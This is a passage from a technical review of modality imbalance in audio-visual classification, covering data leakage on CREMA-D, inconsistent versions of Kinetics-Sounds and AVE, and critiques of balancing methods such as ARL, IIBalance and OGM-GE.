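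Leakage may also inflate the benefit of balancing, because a method that gives the visual encoder more training might also give it more opportunity to memorise faces. But the comparison does not include ordinary joint training on the random split, so we cannot tell how much each method's gain over joint training shrank on new speakers. There, joint training reached 56.7%, and the six methods gained between zero (OGM) and 8.3 points (AUG) over it. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers improved the training schedules of AUG, MMPareto, InfoReg and ReconBoost, while the joint model had the short schedule described above.

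### The case of AUG

Rheude and colleagues looked more closely at AUG as a recent example of how evaluation choices shape published results. AUG is a 2025 balancing method based on boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Its original paper reported that it outperformed a broad range of other methods, and most of the supporting analysis used CREMA-D.

They found several problems with the AUG paper. It reused the split of Peng and colleagues, so the same speakers appeared in training and testing. That split had no separate validation set, so the model was selected on the test clips. The experiments also used different optimisers on different datasets, which complicates comparisons.

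Rheude and colleagues then re-implemented AUG with subject-independent splits, tuned its settings and compared it with SimBaMM, their own simple baseline, which has one encoder per modality and a small Transformer that combines the encoders' features. In five-fold cross-validation on CREMA-D, AUG reached 61.1%, SimBaMM 67.2% and the audio-only model 60.8%. AUG still improved the accuracy of the video branch, but this no longer made the combined classifier better than simpler ones.

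To check whether their version had handicapped AUG, the researchers also tried it with its original type of linear classifier, with a different optimiser and with a search over all of its settings except the encoders. The conclusions did not change.

The two studies got opposite results for AUG on new speakers. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification*, AUG scored 65.0%, which was 8.3 points above ordinary joint training at 56.7%. In the study by Rheude and colleagues, it scored 61.1%, which was 6.2 points below the simple joint model at 67.2%. Accuracy varied by a few points across runs and folds in each study. AUG's own scores were similar, so the disagreement comes mostly from the joint models. As with OGM-GE, whether the balancing method appears to solve a problem depends on the strength of the baseline.

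Rheude and colleagues also corrected the official code of two other methods, DGL (the disentangled gradient learning of Wei, Luo and Luo) and ARL. They separated the speakers and chose the checkpoint on validation clips instead of test clips. DGL fell from 77.48% to 67.3% and ARL from 76.61% to 65.9%.

These drops of 10.2 and 10.7 points cannot be attributed to leakage alone, because Rheude and colleagues changed the speakers, the choice of checkpoint and the size of the training set together. Their 60/20/20 split leaves about 4,465 clips for training, a third fewer than the 6,698 of the original split, and a smaller training set lowers accuracy even without leakage. They fairly treat the whole drop as the effect of a sounder protocol, but the share due to each cause is unknown.

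### Does leakage change the gap between sound and images?

Neither study shows how the type of split affects the gap. The six-method comparison reports only the accuracy of the complete classifier on each split. Rheude and colleagues report audio-only and visual-only accuracies, but only for new speakers. Measuring the effect would require these two accuracies on both kinds of split.

If faces are easier to memorise than voices, leakage would raise visual accuracy most and make the model look more balanced than it is. If voices are easier to memorise, leakage would exaggerate audio dominance. Leakage could also help a separately trained visual model more than the visual branch of a joint model, because the separate model has time to memorise faces, while the joint branch may stop learning before memorising them. This would inflate the measured visual shortfall even if leakage had little effect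 on the dominance gap.

The two subject-independent studies disagree about which modality is stronger, so comparing them with the older random-split results does not help. Rheude and colleagues found audio ahead by 28.9 points, and *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification* found images ahead by 4.6. Both kept training and test speakers separate, so shared speakers cannot explain the difference. Their audio accuracies differ by only 2.6 points but their visual accuracies differ by 30.9, which suggests that the disagreement comes from how they trained the visual network. One team chose a separate, much longer schedule for the images, while the other used a common protocol for every method. Averaging two networks can explain only a small part of the difference.

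A direct test would train the audio-only, visual-only and joint models on both kinds of split, with the same number of training clips and the same schedules, and probe the joint model's encoders in each case. It would also need several sets of test actors, because a tenth of the dataset contains only about nine people, and a few expressive faces or flat voices among them could shift the gap by several points. Across Rheude and colleagues' five folds, the audio-only model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

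## Measured dominance on Kinetics-Sounds and AVE

Kinetics-Sounds and AVE consist of YouTube clips, which vary far more than the scripted recordings of CREMA-D. Measurements of modality dominance on Kinetics-Sounds and AVE conflict badly. In one study the accuracies of the audio and visual branches were within 4 points of each other on both datasets, and in another they were 39 points apart on AVE. Papers on modality imbalance often test on these two datasets and CREMA-D, and usually describe all three as dominated by audio.

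### The 31 or 34 classes of Kinetics-Sounds

Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) built Kinetics-Sounds for *Look, Listen and Learn*, in which they trained a network on unlabelled video to decide whether a frame and one second of sound came from the same clip. They needed labelled clips to compare this with supervised training, so they took 34 Kinetics classes that a person might recognise both by sight and by sound, such as playing the violin, mowing a lawn, tap dancing and blowing one's nose. The dataset has about 19,000 ten-second clips, with 15,000 for training and 1,900 each for validation and testing.

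Kinetics-Sounds clips were selected by class, so many individual clips are still poor examples in one modality. Music at the bowling alley often drowns out the bowling, camera operators talk over the action, and some snow-shovelling videos have a music soundtrack. On the matching task, where chance is 50%, the network reached 74% on Kinetics-Sounds. In informal tests, people scored only a few points higher.

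Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Audiovisual SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* that the 34 classes come from an early version of Kinetics and that later versions dropped some of them. This explains why some papers have fewer than 34 classes, but not why the usual number is 31. Liu and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both use 31 without saying which classes are missing. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, use 34. *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Audio-Visual Action Recognition* (2022) calls its version Kinetics-Sounds32 but describes it as having 34 classes.

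The number of clips varies too:

| Study | Classes | Training clips | Test clips | Training clips per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arandjelović and Zisserman | 34 | 15,000 | 1,900 | 441 |
| Liu and colleagues | 31 | 14,739 | 2,545 | 475 |
| Vo and colleagues | 31 | 22,408 | 3,000 | 723 |

Liu and colleagues attribute their missing clips to deleted YouTube videos and corrupted files. Vo and colleagues' version, by contrast, has fewer classes than the original but about 6,000 more clips, so they must have drawn on a larger pool of videos. The number of classes has little effect on chance accuracy, which is 2.9% with 34 classes and 3.2% with 31. The number of clips per class probably matters more, especially for an encoder that starts from random weights.

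The choice of classes also affects which modality looks stronger. On all 400 classes of Kinetics, Xiao and colleagues measured 24.8% accuracy for an audio-only network and 75.6% for a video-only one. On Kinetics-Sounds, most studies find audio ahead. This is partly because its classes were chosen for actions that make a sound, and probably partly because of the visual encoder. The video network of Xiao and colleagues was much larger than a ResNet-18 and followed motion across many frames. Their audio network still began to overfit in about a third as many epochs as the video network, so audio can be learned faster even where it is much less accurate.

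### AVE as a clip-classification dataset

*Audio-Visual Event Localization in Unconstrained Videos* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2018) introduced AVE, a dataset for locating events in time. It contains 4,143 ten-second clips from AudioSet in 28 classes, including barking dogs, frying food and guitar playing. An event counts only while it is both visible and audible, and each clip has an event that lasts at least two seconds. The original task is to label each one-second segment as one of the 28 events or as background, so the paper's accuracy is the share of segments that a model labels correctly.

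Papers on modality imbalance ignore when the event occurs and use it as the clip's only label. This loses little information, because the event fills all ten seconds in 66.4% of the clips. *Temporal Label-Refinement for Weakly-Supervised Audio-Visual Event Localization* (2023) shows that repeating the correct clip label across all ten segments gets 82.2% of segments right, although it never identifies a background segment. Clip accuracy and segment accuracy are still not interchangeable, since a model that classified 80% of clips correctly and repeated its answer across each clip would get only about 66% of segments right.

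The standard AVE split has 3,339 training, 402 validation and 402 test clips. The test set has about 14 clips per class, and each clip accounts for 0.25 points of accuracy. A lead of one or two points is therefore four to eight clips, which is smaller than the standard error of 2.4 points at 65% accuracy.

Tian and colleagues trained a model on each modality, using features from networks pretrained on other data. The audio model labelled 59.5% of segments correctly, the image model 55.3%, and a model using both 71.4%. The audio model was much better on dogs, speech and crying babies. The image model was better on cars, motorcycles, trains and buses, because outdoor recordings often mix several sounds or capture the relevant one only faintly.

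With a stronger image network, images overtake audio in overall accuracy. *Dual-modality seq2seq network for audio-visual event localization* (2019) reports that the same method reaches 65.0% from images alone with features from ResNet-152, a much deeper network than the VGG network that gave 55.3%. Images then lead audio by 5.5 points on the same clips and labels.

### Accuracies with one input and with both

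The table gives accuracies in %.

| Dataset | Study | What the single-input figures describe | Audio | Visual | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | Xu and colleagues | unimodal references | 55.06 | 45.31 | 65.63 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Xiong and colleagues | branches | 52.03 | 35.47 | 64.61 |
| AVE | Tian and colleagues | unimodal references, scored on segments | 59.5 | 55.3 | 71.4 |
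| AVE | Xiong and colleagues | branches | 63.93 | 24.63 | 69.65 |

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders for 70 epochs. They mention pretraining only for the text network they used on another dataset, so these encoders probably started from random weights. Xiong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for the images and a one-dimensional convolutional network for the sound, and trained for 50 epochs. They do not say whether they pretrained the encoders or how they measured the accuracy of a single branch.

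In the unimodal references of Xu and colleagues, audio leads by 9.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds, while the two modalities are only 1.3 points apart on CREMA-D. Audio's advantage on Kinetics-Sounds therefore does not come from joint training, which makes equally accurate branches a less natural target. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since the references of Xia and colleagues are only 3.9 points apart. Xu and colleagues also report a fusion gain of 10.6 points, so a classifier with both inputs does much better than either modality alone.

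On AVE, the joint model of Xiong and colleagues classified 280 of the 402 test clips correctly. Its audio branch classified 257 correctly and its visual branch 99, a dominance gap of 39.3 points, which is too large to be sampling error. The gap does not show how much joint training contributed to it, because there are no separately trained unimodal models from the same set-up for comparison.

Their results with other training methods give a rough estimate. On AVE, the best visual branch from any method scored 48.1% and the best audio branch scored 67.5%. These encoder designs can reach at least those accuracies, so the ordinary joint model fell short by at least 23.5 points for images and 3.6 points for sound. If the best branches are a fair stand-in for references, about half of the 39-point gap comes from joint training, and the remaining 19 points or so reflect what these encoders can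 learn from a small dataset.

On Kinetics-Sounds, the best audio and image branches were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 60.2%. The image accuracy is 15 points above the visual-only reference of Xu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 frames per second, which may explain much of the difference. A single visual-only reference is therefore a poor measure of how much information the images contain.

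### Opposite rankings of the same datasets

Vo and colleagues measured unimodal accuracy gaps of 3.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds and 1.7 points on AVE, using linear probes that run during ordinary joint training. Both gaps were far below their 15-point threshold for high imbalance. This held for all five random seeds, and the average gap over seeds was small at every epoch they checked. By this measure AVE is the least imbalanced of their seven classification datasets, although they describe it in one appendix as having high audio-visual imbalance.

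Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. On both datasets, the audio branch's loss fell gradually during training while the visual branch's loss stayed high. On Kinetics-Sounds, even the clips they call balanced had an average confidence gap well away from zero after the warm-up phase. They conclude that the sound in this dataset is much higher quality than the images.

The disagreement extends to the order of the datasets. The table compares three measures of imbalance, where a higher number means more imbalance:

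| | Probe gap during training (Vo and colleagues), points | Clips outside the balanced group (Liu and colleagues), % | Gap between branches (Xiong and colleagues), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 26.8 | 14.0 | 23.4 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 3.8 | 48.1 | 16.6 |
| AVE | 1.7 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Each dataset is the most imbalanced by one of the measures. The measures use different scales, but if dominance were mainly a property of the data, they should still rank the datasets similarly. The rankings likely conflict because of differences in the encoders' starting weights, the clips used to score the probes, and the use of loss instead of accuracy.

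### Pretrained and random encoders

For Kinetics-Sounds and AVE, Vo and colleagues started both encoders from weights pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while Liu and colleagues started theirs from random weights. Both groups used ResNet-18 encoders, late fusion and almost the same AVE training clips, so the starting weights are the largest difference between their models.

Pretraining on photographs should help the visual encoder more than the audio encoder, because video frames look more like photographs than spectrograms do. A pretrained visual encoder has useful features from the first epoch, so it can contribute to the joint prediction before the audio encoder has fitted the training clips and shrunk the shared error signal.

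Joint accuracy depends heavily on pretraining. On AVE, ordinary joint training reached 86.5% in the experiments of Vo and colleagues, who used pretrained encoders, and 64.7% in those of Liu and colleagues, who started from random weights. On Kinetics-Sounds the figures were 79.1% and 65.5%. The joint models of Xu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also scored about 65% on Kinetics-Sounds, which suggests that their encoders started from random weights too.

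AVE accuracies from different papers are therefore not comparable. A balancing method that reaches 78% from random weights is not necessarily worse than ordinary joint training that reaches 87% from pretrained weights. The 71.4% reported by Tian and colleagues is accuracy over segments, including background, so it can't be compared directly with the 69.65% reported by Xiong and colleagues. Vo and colleagues chose the epoch with the best test accuracy, which raises their figures somewhat.

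The effect of OGM-GE, which slows the stronger encoder's training, also suggests that dominance depends on the starting weights. On Kinetics-Sounds it raised accuracy by 1.4 points for Xu and colleagues, 2.2 for Xiong and colleagues and 3.3 for Liu and colleagues. With the pretrained encoders of Vo and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. This would be expected if pretraining had removed most of the dominance, since slowing an encoder that is barely ahead lowers accuracy without helping the other one learn.

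Vo and colleagues found a large gap on only one audio-visual dataset, CREMA-D, where they trained the encoders from random weights. They used pretrained encoders for all the audio-visual datasets with small gaps, so their comparison of datasets mixes differences in the data with differences in the starting weights.

### Probes scored on training clips

Vo and colleagues score their probes on the encoders' own training clips. If both encoders memorise those clips, both probes approach 100% and the gap approaches zero, however different the branches are on new clips. This is plausible for AVE, where a pretrained ResNet-18 trains for 100 epochs on only 3,328 clips. Probe accuracies of 99% and 97% would give the same 2-point gap as accuracies of 60% and 58%, though the two results would mean different things. Vo and colleagues report only the gap for AVE and Kinetics-Sounds, so readers cannot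 tell how close the probes were to 100%.

The probes may also have been trained too little to show a difference between the modalities. Each AVE probe had at most about 260 training steps, with 32 clips per step, to learn 28 classes, while the CREMA-D probes had 500 steps to learn six. Two undertrained probes could have similar accuracies even if one encoder's features are much better.

Vo and colleagues' other datasets provide some evidence that scoring on training clips does not hide large gaps. On CREMA-D, CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS, the gap during training was at least about as large as the gap measured by probes on saved checkpoints. If AVE followed this pattern, its gap on new clips would also be small. But on CREMA-D only the audio encoder came close to fitting the training clips completely, so it differs from a case where both encoders do. Probes on saved checkpoints for AVE and Kinetics-Sounds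 would settle the question, but they do not report any.

### Loss and accuracy

Liu and colleagues base their claim about AVE and Kinetics-Sounds mainly on loss curves, which they obtained with OGM-GE's logit split. A high visual loss need not mean a low visual accuracy. Suppose that on every AVE clip the visual branch scores the correct class 1 higher than each of the other 27 classes, and the audio branch scores it 6 higher. Both branches classify every clip correctly, but the visual branch's confidence in the correct class is only 9%, which gives a loss of 2.4, while the audio branch's is 94%, which gives a loss of 0.06. A branch that only guesses has a loss of 3.3, so by loss the visual branch looks much closer to guessing than to the audio branch.

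Joint training can produce this pattern because it does little to increase the visual scores once the audio is enough to classify a clip. Linear probes on the same network could still show a small gap between audio and visual accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also compared accuracies, so the loss is not the whole explanation. During warm-up, the branches differed by 10 to 20 points, even with an additional loss for each branch, which should have helped the visual encoder. They do not give a figure for each dataset. Xiong and colleagues also found large accuracy gaps on both datasets, so the visual branch seems to do worse when the encoders are not pretrained.

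Pretraining is the best-supported explanation for the conflict. Measuring dominance with training clips and loss curves may have exaggerated the conflict. A direct test would train joint models on both datasets, from pretrained and from random weights, and probe all the encoders on held-out clips.

### Changing only the starting weights on AVE

Vo and colleagues ran half of that test. They kept the AVE clips and the network design fixed, started the encoders either from ImageNet weights or from random weights, and trained five seeds in each condition. They compared ordinary joint training with their probe-based boost, both alone and combined with OGM-GE. But they report only the accuracy of the complete classifier, not the gap between its branches. The table gives changes from ordinary joint training in points:

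| | Pretrained encoders | Random encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Boost alone | +0.87 | +0.42 |
| Boost and OGM-GE | +0.69 | −4.56 |

With pretrained encoders, ordinary joint training reached 86.54% and the combination 87.23%. The 0.69-point gain amounts to fewer than three test clips and is not statistically significant. The 4.56-point loss amounts to about 18 clips and is significant (p < 0.001). The significance test accounts for variation between training runs, but every run used the same 402 test clips, so the size of the loss on other clips is less certain.

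Vo and colleagues blame OGM-GE for the failure on AVE, because the boost did no harm without it. They argue that ImageNet weights create the asymmetry between encoders that OGM-GE assumes, while two randomly initialised encoders are both undertrained on so few clips, so slowing either one destabilises training. They add that random initialisation alone can't explain the failure, since the same combination gained 9.86 points on CREMA-D from random weights. They attribute the failure to AVE's small training set and the weak asymmetry between its modalities.

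The training set is certainly small, with about 119 clips per class in AVE compared with about 1,100 in CREMA-D. The claim about asymmetry is harder to accept. Their own probes found a gap of only 1.7 points with the pretrained encoders that supposedly create the asymmetry. Liu and colleagues saw the audio branch pull far ahead on the same dataset with random encoders, which supposedly lack it.

OGM-GE alone does not usually cause such a loss on AVE. It gained 1.0 point (four clips) in Liu and colleagues' experiments with random encoders and lost 0.5 points (about two clips) in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. The 4.56-point loss may therefore come from the interaction between OGM-GE and the boost, or from a detail of Vo and colleagues' set-up. Training with OGM-GE alone from random weights in that set-up would help separate these possibilities.

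Xiong and colleagues' results suggest another reason why slowing the audio encoder might reduce accuracy on AVE. OGM-GE lowered the accuracy of their audio branch from 63.9% to 62.5% and raised that of their visual branch from 24.6% to 27.4%, and the joint model's accuracy fell slightly. If a visual encoder can learn only a little from 119 clips per class, it cannot make up for what the audio encoder loses. Slowing the audio encoder would then do more harm on a small dataset when audio has a strong lead, contrary to the explanation of Vo and colleagues. Measuring the accuracy gap between the branches of their from-scratch models would show which explanation fits better.

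## Whether a more balanced classifier is a more accurate one

Researchers usually measure modality dominance because they expect a classifier with less of it to be more accurate. The evidence for this is good on CREMA-D and much weaker on other datasets. Some methods close much of the accuracy gap between the audio and visual branches without making the classifier more accurate, and well-tuned models with no balancing often match the balanced ones.

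### Accuracy as the imbalance falls

Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of balancing methods, testing 17 of them on seven datasets. On each dataset, every method used the same encoders and training schedule. One method could not be compared on three of the datasets. In 110 of the remaining 116 combinations of method and dataset, the balancing method was more accurate than ordinary joint training.

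The gain varied a lot between datasets. The table covers the six datasets with two modalities. UCF-101 combines video frames with optical flow, Food-101 combines pictures with text, and Xia and colleagues built Balanced AV to have an even spread of audio-preferred and visual-preferred clips. Accuracies are in %, and gaps and gains are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Unimodal references | Gap between references | Joint training | Average gain from balancing |
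|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 59.4, 58.1 | 1.3 | 65.5 | 5.6 |
| UCF-101 | 70.6, 78.6 | 8.1 | 81.8 | 2.3 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 55.1, 45.3 | 9.8 | 65.6 | 2.5 |
| VGGSound | 41.3, 30.4 | 10.8 | 48.1 | 1.1 |
| Balanced AV | 65.3, 50.6 | 14.8 | 73.3 | 0.9 |
| Food-101 | 86.2, 65.7 | 20.5 | 91.7 | 0.9 |

Balancing tended to help most where the two references were close. This makes sense if a weak branch with an informative input has more to recover than one with a poor input. But there were only six datasets, and accuracy on Food-101 was already so high that the 0.9-point gain there removed about a tenth of the remaining errors, a larger share than on VGGSound.

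Xu and colleagues also tested whether reducing imbalance raises accuracy. They varied the settings of a balancing method and recorded the joint model's accuracy and its Shapley imbalance, which for two modalities is the size of the gap between the branches. They plot the results on CREMA-D for two methods, AGM and Gradient-Blending. Starting from ordinary joint training, accuracy at first rose as imbalance fell. They call the setting with the highest accuracy the relative balance point and the setting with the lowest imbalance the absolute balance point. Accuracy was lower at the absolute balance point than at the relative one, and could fall below that of ordinary joint training.

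By definition, the absolute balance point could at best have tied with the setting chosen for having the highest accuracy. It was also less accurate than ordinary joint training, and that result is more informative because the definitions don't require it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how much information the modalities contain, so that forcing them to be equal makes the model undervalue the better one. This is reasonable for Food-101 but fits CREMA-D poorly, since their own references there differ by only 1.3 points. A simpler explanation is that the strongest settings damage the audio encoder. If the audio branch has an accuracy of 58% and the visual branch 27%, the imbalance reaches zero if the visual branch rises to 58%, but also if the audio branch falls to 27%.

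### Why the best reliance may be unequal

Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) argue in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* that equal reliance on the two modalities is the wrong target in principle. They started from an experiment on CREMA-D in which accuracy rose when they multiplied the gradient of the audio encoder, the stronger one, by five. Accuracy should have fallen if imbalance were the problem.

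The result has another possible explanation. The same three researchers had found in their work on disentangled gradients that joint training also shrinks the audio encoder's gradient. The fivefold increase may only have made up for this, in which case the experiment shows that the stronger encoder was undertrained too.

Their theory treats the joint prediction as a weighted sum of the branches' scores:

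$$f = w_a s_a + w_v s_v, \qquad w_a + w_v = 1$$

The expected error of a prediction has a part due to bias, which is systematic error, and a part due to variance, which is random error. If the random errors of the branches are independent, the variance of the sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = w_a^2 V_a + w_v^2 V_v$$

Substituting $w_v = 1 - w_a$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $w_a V_a = w_v V_v$, so

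$$w_a = \frac{V_v}{V_a + V_v}, \qquad \frac{w_a}{w_v} = \frac{1/V_a}{1/V_v}$$

The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so equal weights are best only if the variances are equal. For example, if the audio variance is 1 and the visual variance is 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the variance of the prediction is $0.64 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 4 = 0.8$. Equal weights give $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$, which is worse than the variance of 1 from audio alone.

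This rule is standard for combining independent, unbiased estimates, but the estimates from a classifier's branches may be correlated or biased. The formula leaves out the covariance, which is positive if both branches tend to make the same errors. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would make the best weights 1 and 0, so the classifier should ignore the images. Bias in the audio branch can instead shift weight toward the images. If the errors are independent but the audio branch has a bias of 1.5 and the visual branch has none, the weights that minimise the total error are about 0.55 and 0.45.

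Wei and colleagues set bias aside because they hold that no pair of positive weights can cancel it. This is true if both branches err in the same direction, but positive weights can cancel the bias if one branch tends to score too high and the other too low.

The paper's definition of variance is also a problem. In the standard theory, variance is how much a prediction for a given clip would change if the model were trained on different data. The paper instead defines it as the spread of a branch's scores across clips, so a branch that gave every clip the same scores would have zero variance and receive all the weight.

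### From the formula to a training method

The training method that Wei and colleagues build on this argument is called ARL (asymmetric representation learning). It compares two ratios. The dependence ratio describes how much the model currently relies on each modality, and for a single clip it is

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(s_a)_y}{\mathrm{softmax}(s_v)_y}$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This is the discrepancy ratio for one clip instead of a batch. The target ratio $q$ should be the inverse ratio of the variances. To estimate it, they replace each variance with the entropy of the branch's class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. If the audio entropy is 0.4 and the visual entropy is 1.2, the target is 3.

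ARL then scales the gradients. The audio encoder's gradient is multiplied by $1 + a$ and the visual encoder's by $2 - a$, where

$$a = \frac{e^{Tq}}{e^{Tq} + e^{Td}}$$

and $T$ is 8 for CREMA-D. If the target is 3 and the current ratio is 2.5, $a$ is 0.98, so the audio gradient nearly doubles and the visual gradient hardly changes. When the ratios match, both gradients grow by half. ARL also gives each branch a loss of its own.

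On CREMA-D, ARL reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for ordinary joint training. Adding only a separate loss for each branch raised accuracy to 67.2%, and adding only the gradient scaling raised it to 70.2%. The dependence ratio and the target both settled near 3 during training, and Wei and colleagues conclude from this that the best ratio is 3 rather than 1.

The curves do not establish that 3 is the best ratio. ARL pushes the dependence ratio towards the target, so the two should meet whatever the target is. Showing that 3 is best would require training models with other ratios and comparing their accuracy. The target is also computed from training clips, on which an encoder that has memorised its data is very confident and so has low entropy. On CREMA-D, the audio encoder tends to overfit more. The paper's unimodal reference accuracies instead favour images, at 62.2% against 57.3%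 for audio.

The gains also depend on the network. With Swin-Base, a much larger image network pretrained on ImageNet, ARL raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 77.7% to 80.0%, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 17.8 with the small network. On AVE, the gain was about 6.6 points with the large network and 6.7 with the small one.

### Budgets based on confidence

Xiong and colleagues also reject equal contributions as a goal. Their method, IIBalance, gives each modality an intrinsic information budget, an estimate of how much it can reliably contribute. They first train a separate model on each modality, then measure how confident it is on average:

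$$B_m = \text{average of } \left(1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the class probabilities}}{\log C}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. $B_m$ is 1 for a model that is always certain and 0 for one that spreads its probability evenly. A softmax with a temperature of 0.07 turns these values into budgets that add up to 1:

$$\beta_m = \frac{e^{B_m/0.07}}{\sum_k e^{B_k/0.07}}$$

The low temperature makes the budgets sensitive to small differences in $B$. If $B$ is 0.70 for sound and 0.63 for images, the budgets are 0.73 and 0.27. If $B$ for images is 0.56 instead, the budgets are 0.88 and 0.12.

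During training, the method pulls the weaker modality's features towards class averages of the stronger modality's features, in proportion to the difference between the budgets. In the fused prediction, each modality's weight is the product of its budget, a learned correction, and a term that falls when its branch's prediction for the clip is uncertain.

Like ARL's target, the budget measures confidence rather than correctness. Xiong and colleagues compute it on the training clips after training each model to convergence. Two models that have both memorised those clips would have almost equal budgets, even if they performed very differently on new clips.

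IIBalance reached 76.0% on Kinetics-Sounds, 86.5% on CREMA-D and 78.2% on AVE, 8.6 to 15.6 points higher than ordinary joint training. Another method, GGDM, scored 87.1% on CREMA-D, although Xiong and colleagues say IIBalance was the best method on all three datasets.

The budgets contributed little. Replacing them with equal ones lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 1.4 on CREMA-D and 1.1 on AVE, while removing the pull towards the class averages lowered it by 2.7 to 4.1 points. These results are hard to reconcile, because by the paper's formula equal budgets should reduce the pull to zero, which would be the same as removing it. The version with equal budgets must have kept a nonzero pull.

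### Smaller gaps with and without higher accuracy

The table gives the accuracy gap between the audio and visual branches, in points, and the joint accuracy, in %, for ten training methods from the same experiments. A negative gap means the visual branch was more accurate.

| Method | Kinetics-Sounds: gap | Accuracy | CREMA-D: gap | Accuracy | AVE: gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 16.6 | 64.6 | 23.4 | 70.8 | 39.3 | 69.7 |
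| MSLR | 8.6 | 65.9 | 21.9 | 71.5 | 36.6 | 68.9 |
| OGM-GE | 13.2 | 66.8 | 22.0 | 71.1 | 35.1 | 69.1 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 14.6 | 65.3 | 24.3 | 69.3 | 22.1 | 69.7 |
| PMR | 18.0 | 65.7 | −8.2 | 75.5 | 27.6 | 70.9 |
| AGM | 16.5 | 66.2 | 25.8 | 77.9 | 21.5 | 71.0 |
| Gradient-Blending | 10.8 | 68.9 | −3.0 | 73.4 | 21.1 | 71.8 |
| MMPareto | 3.4 | 70.1 | −2.9 | 78.5 | 19.0 | 75.8 |
| GGDM | 2.4 | 75.9 | −13.1 | 87.1 | 19.7 | 77.1 |
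| IIBalance | 1.2 | 76.0 | −12.0 | 86.5 | 19.4 | 78.2 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, the three methods with the smallest gaps were also the most accurate. On CREMA-D, the two most accurate models had visual branches 12 to 13 points more accurate than their audio branches, while Gradient-Blending's branches were nearly equal in accuracy and it scored about 13 points lower than those two models. AGM had the largest gap but still beat ordinary joint training by 7 points.

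The clearest case of better balance without better accuracy is on the AVE dataset. Wu and colleagues' method cut the gap between audio and visual accuracy from 39.3 to 22.1 points, but joint accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points. The visual branch gained 14.1 points and the audio branch lost 3.2.

Balancing often lowers the stronger branch's accuracy. On AVE, six of the eight existing methods made the audio branch 0.8 to 3.3 points less accurate than ordinary joint training did. MMPareto, GGDM and IIBalance improved both branches on all three datasets and had the highest joint accuracy on each. Joint accuracy seems to depend more on improving the encoders than on making them equally strong.

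Wei and colleagues attribute a drop in joint accuracy on AVE to the loss of audio accuracy. In their experiments, OGM-GE, AGM and PMR scored 0.5, 1.7 and 2.5 points below ordinary joint training on AVE, although all three improved accuracy on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds. Images were a weak input in their AVE set-up, where the visual-only reference scored 31.4% and the audio-only reference 62.2%. But the drops equal only two to ten of the 402 test clips, and Xiong and colleagues found small gains on AVE for AGM and PMR.

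The linear probes of Vo and colleagues on CREMA-D provide the best evidence in favour of balance. For eight training methods with both a probe gap and a joint accuracy, ranking by smallest gap gives almost the same order as ranking by highest accuracy. The method with the smallest gap (2.3 points) reached 71.5%, ordinary joint training (a 12.5-point gap) reached 61.6%, and AGM (37.6 points) reached 57.4%.

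Because the audio probe barely changes across these methods, the gap mostly reflects the accuracy of the visual encoder. The result could therefore come from better balance or from better visual features.

### Predicting where balancing will help

A gap measured before balancing could still be useful if it predicted which classifiers would benefit. The table compares the probe gaps that Vo and colleagues measured during ordinary joint training, sorted by their 15-point boundary, with the change in accuracy from OGM-GE, averaged over five seeds:

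| Dataset | Gap, points | Imbalance group | Joint training, % | Change with OGM-GE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 26.8 | high | 61.59 | +7.55 |
| CMU-MOSI | 22.2 | high | 72.42 | +0.26 |
| CH-SIMS | 17.8 | high | 70.42 | +2.05 |
| Twitter15 | 15.0 | low | 66.60 | −0.27 |
| Sarcasm | 7.6 | low | 82.40 | −0.59 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 3.8 | low | 79.05 | −1.80 |
| AVE | 1.7 | low | 86.54 | +0.42 |

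The boundary separates the datasets that OGM-GE helped from those it hurt fairly well. OGM-GE helped on all three datasets in the high group and hurt on three of the four in the low group. The changes on CMU-MOSI, Twitter15 and AVE are small compared with the variation between seeds. The other four changes are clearer, and all of them fit the grouping. OGM-GE helped on CREMA-D and CH-SIMS, which are in the high group, and hurt on Sarcasm and Kinetics-Sounds, which are in the low group.

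The size of the gap is a weaker guide to the size of the gain. CMU-MOSI has the second-largest gap but hardly any gain. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with seven datasets.

The probes also support the view that the large gaps on the sentiment datasets reflect weak inputs. When Vo and colleagues boosted the gradients of the weaker encoders on these datasets, the text encoder's probe accuracy also rose, and the gap barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.3 points on CH-SIMS and from 22.1 to 22.5 on CMU-MOSI. They acknowledge that their method cannot tell an undertrained modality from an uninformative one without probing the encoders afterwards.

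The optimiser also affects whether balancing can work. Vo and colleagues trained their audio-visual models with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. For the sentiment and text-image datasets they used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size and so cancels much of any rescaling. On CMU-MOSI, multiplying the audio encoder's gradient by about 1.48 made its weight updates only 17% larger. Adding this boost to OGM-GE lowered accuracy by 0.09 points with Adam and raised it by 1.69 points with SGD, although the untuned SGD models were much less accurate. A small gain on CMU-MOSI may therefore partly reflect how little the balancing method changed the weight updates.

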